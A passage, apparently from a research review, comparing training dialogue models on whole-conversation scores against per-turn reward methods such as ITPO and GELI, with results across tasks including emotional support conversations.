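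Much of the improvement in the experiments above required no turn rewards. In ITPO's three tasks, sharing the conversation score achieved 49%, 62% and 91% of the best method's gain over the untrained model. In the paired scenarios, GRPO with the outcome alone achieved about three quarters of the best method's gain. The results were weaker in the emotional support conversations, which ran to 15 or 30 turns. Training on totals achieved 72% of the gain for one model but less than a third for the other two in the table.

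Training on the conversation's score alone is therefore a strong choice when conversations are short and new scores are easy to get. A developer who has only a fixed log of old scores needs a reward model, but it can predict the score of the whole conversation and give that as a single reward at the end. Its errors can still mislead the policy, but the developer no longer depends on how credit is divided among turns, which the scores don't determine. Neither GELI study compared its policies with one trained this way, so we don't know whether dividing the ratings among turns helped.
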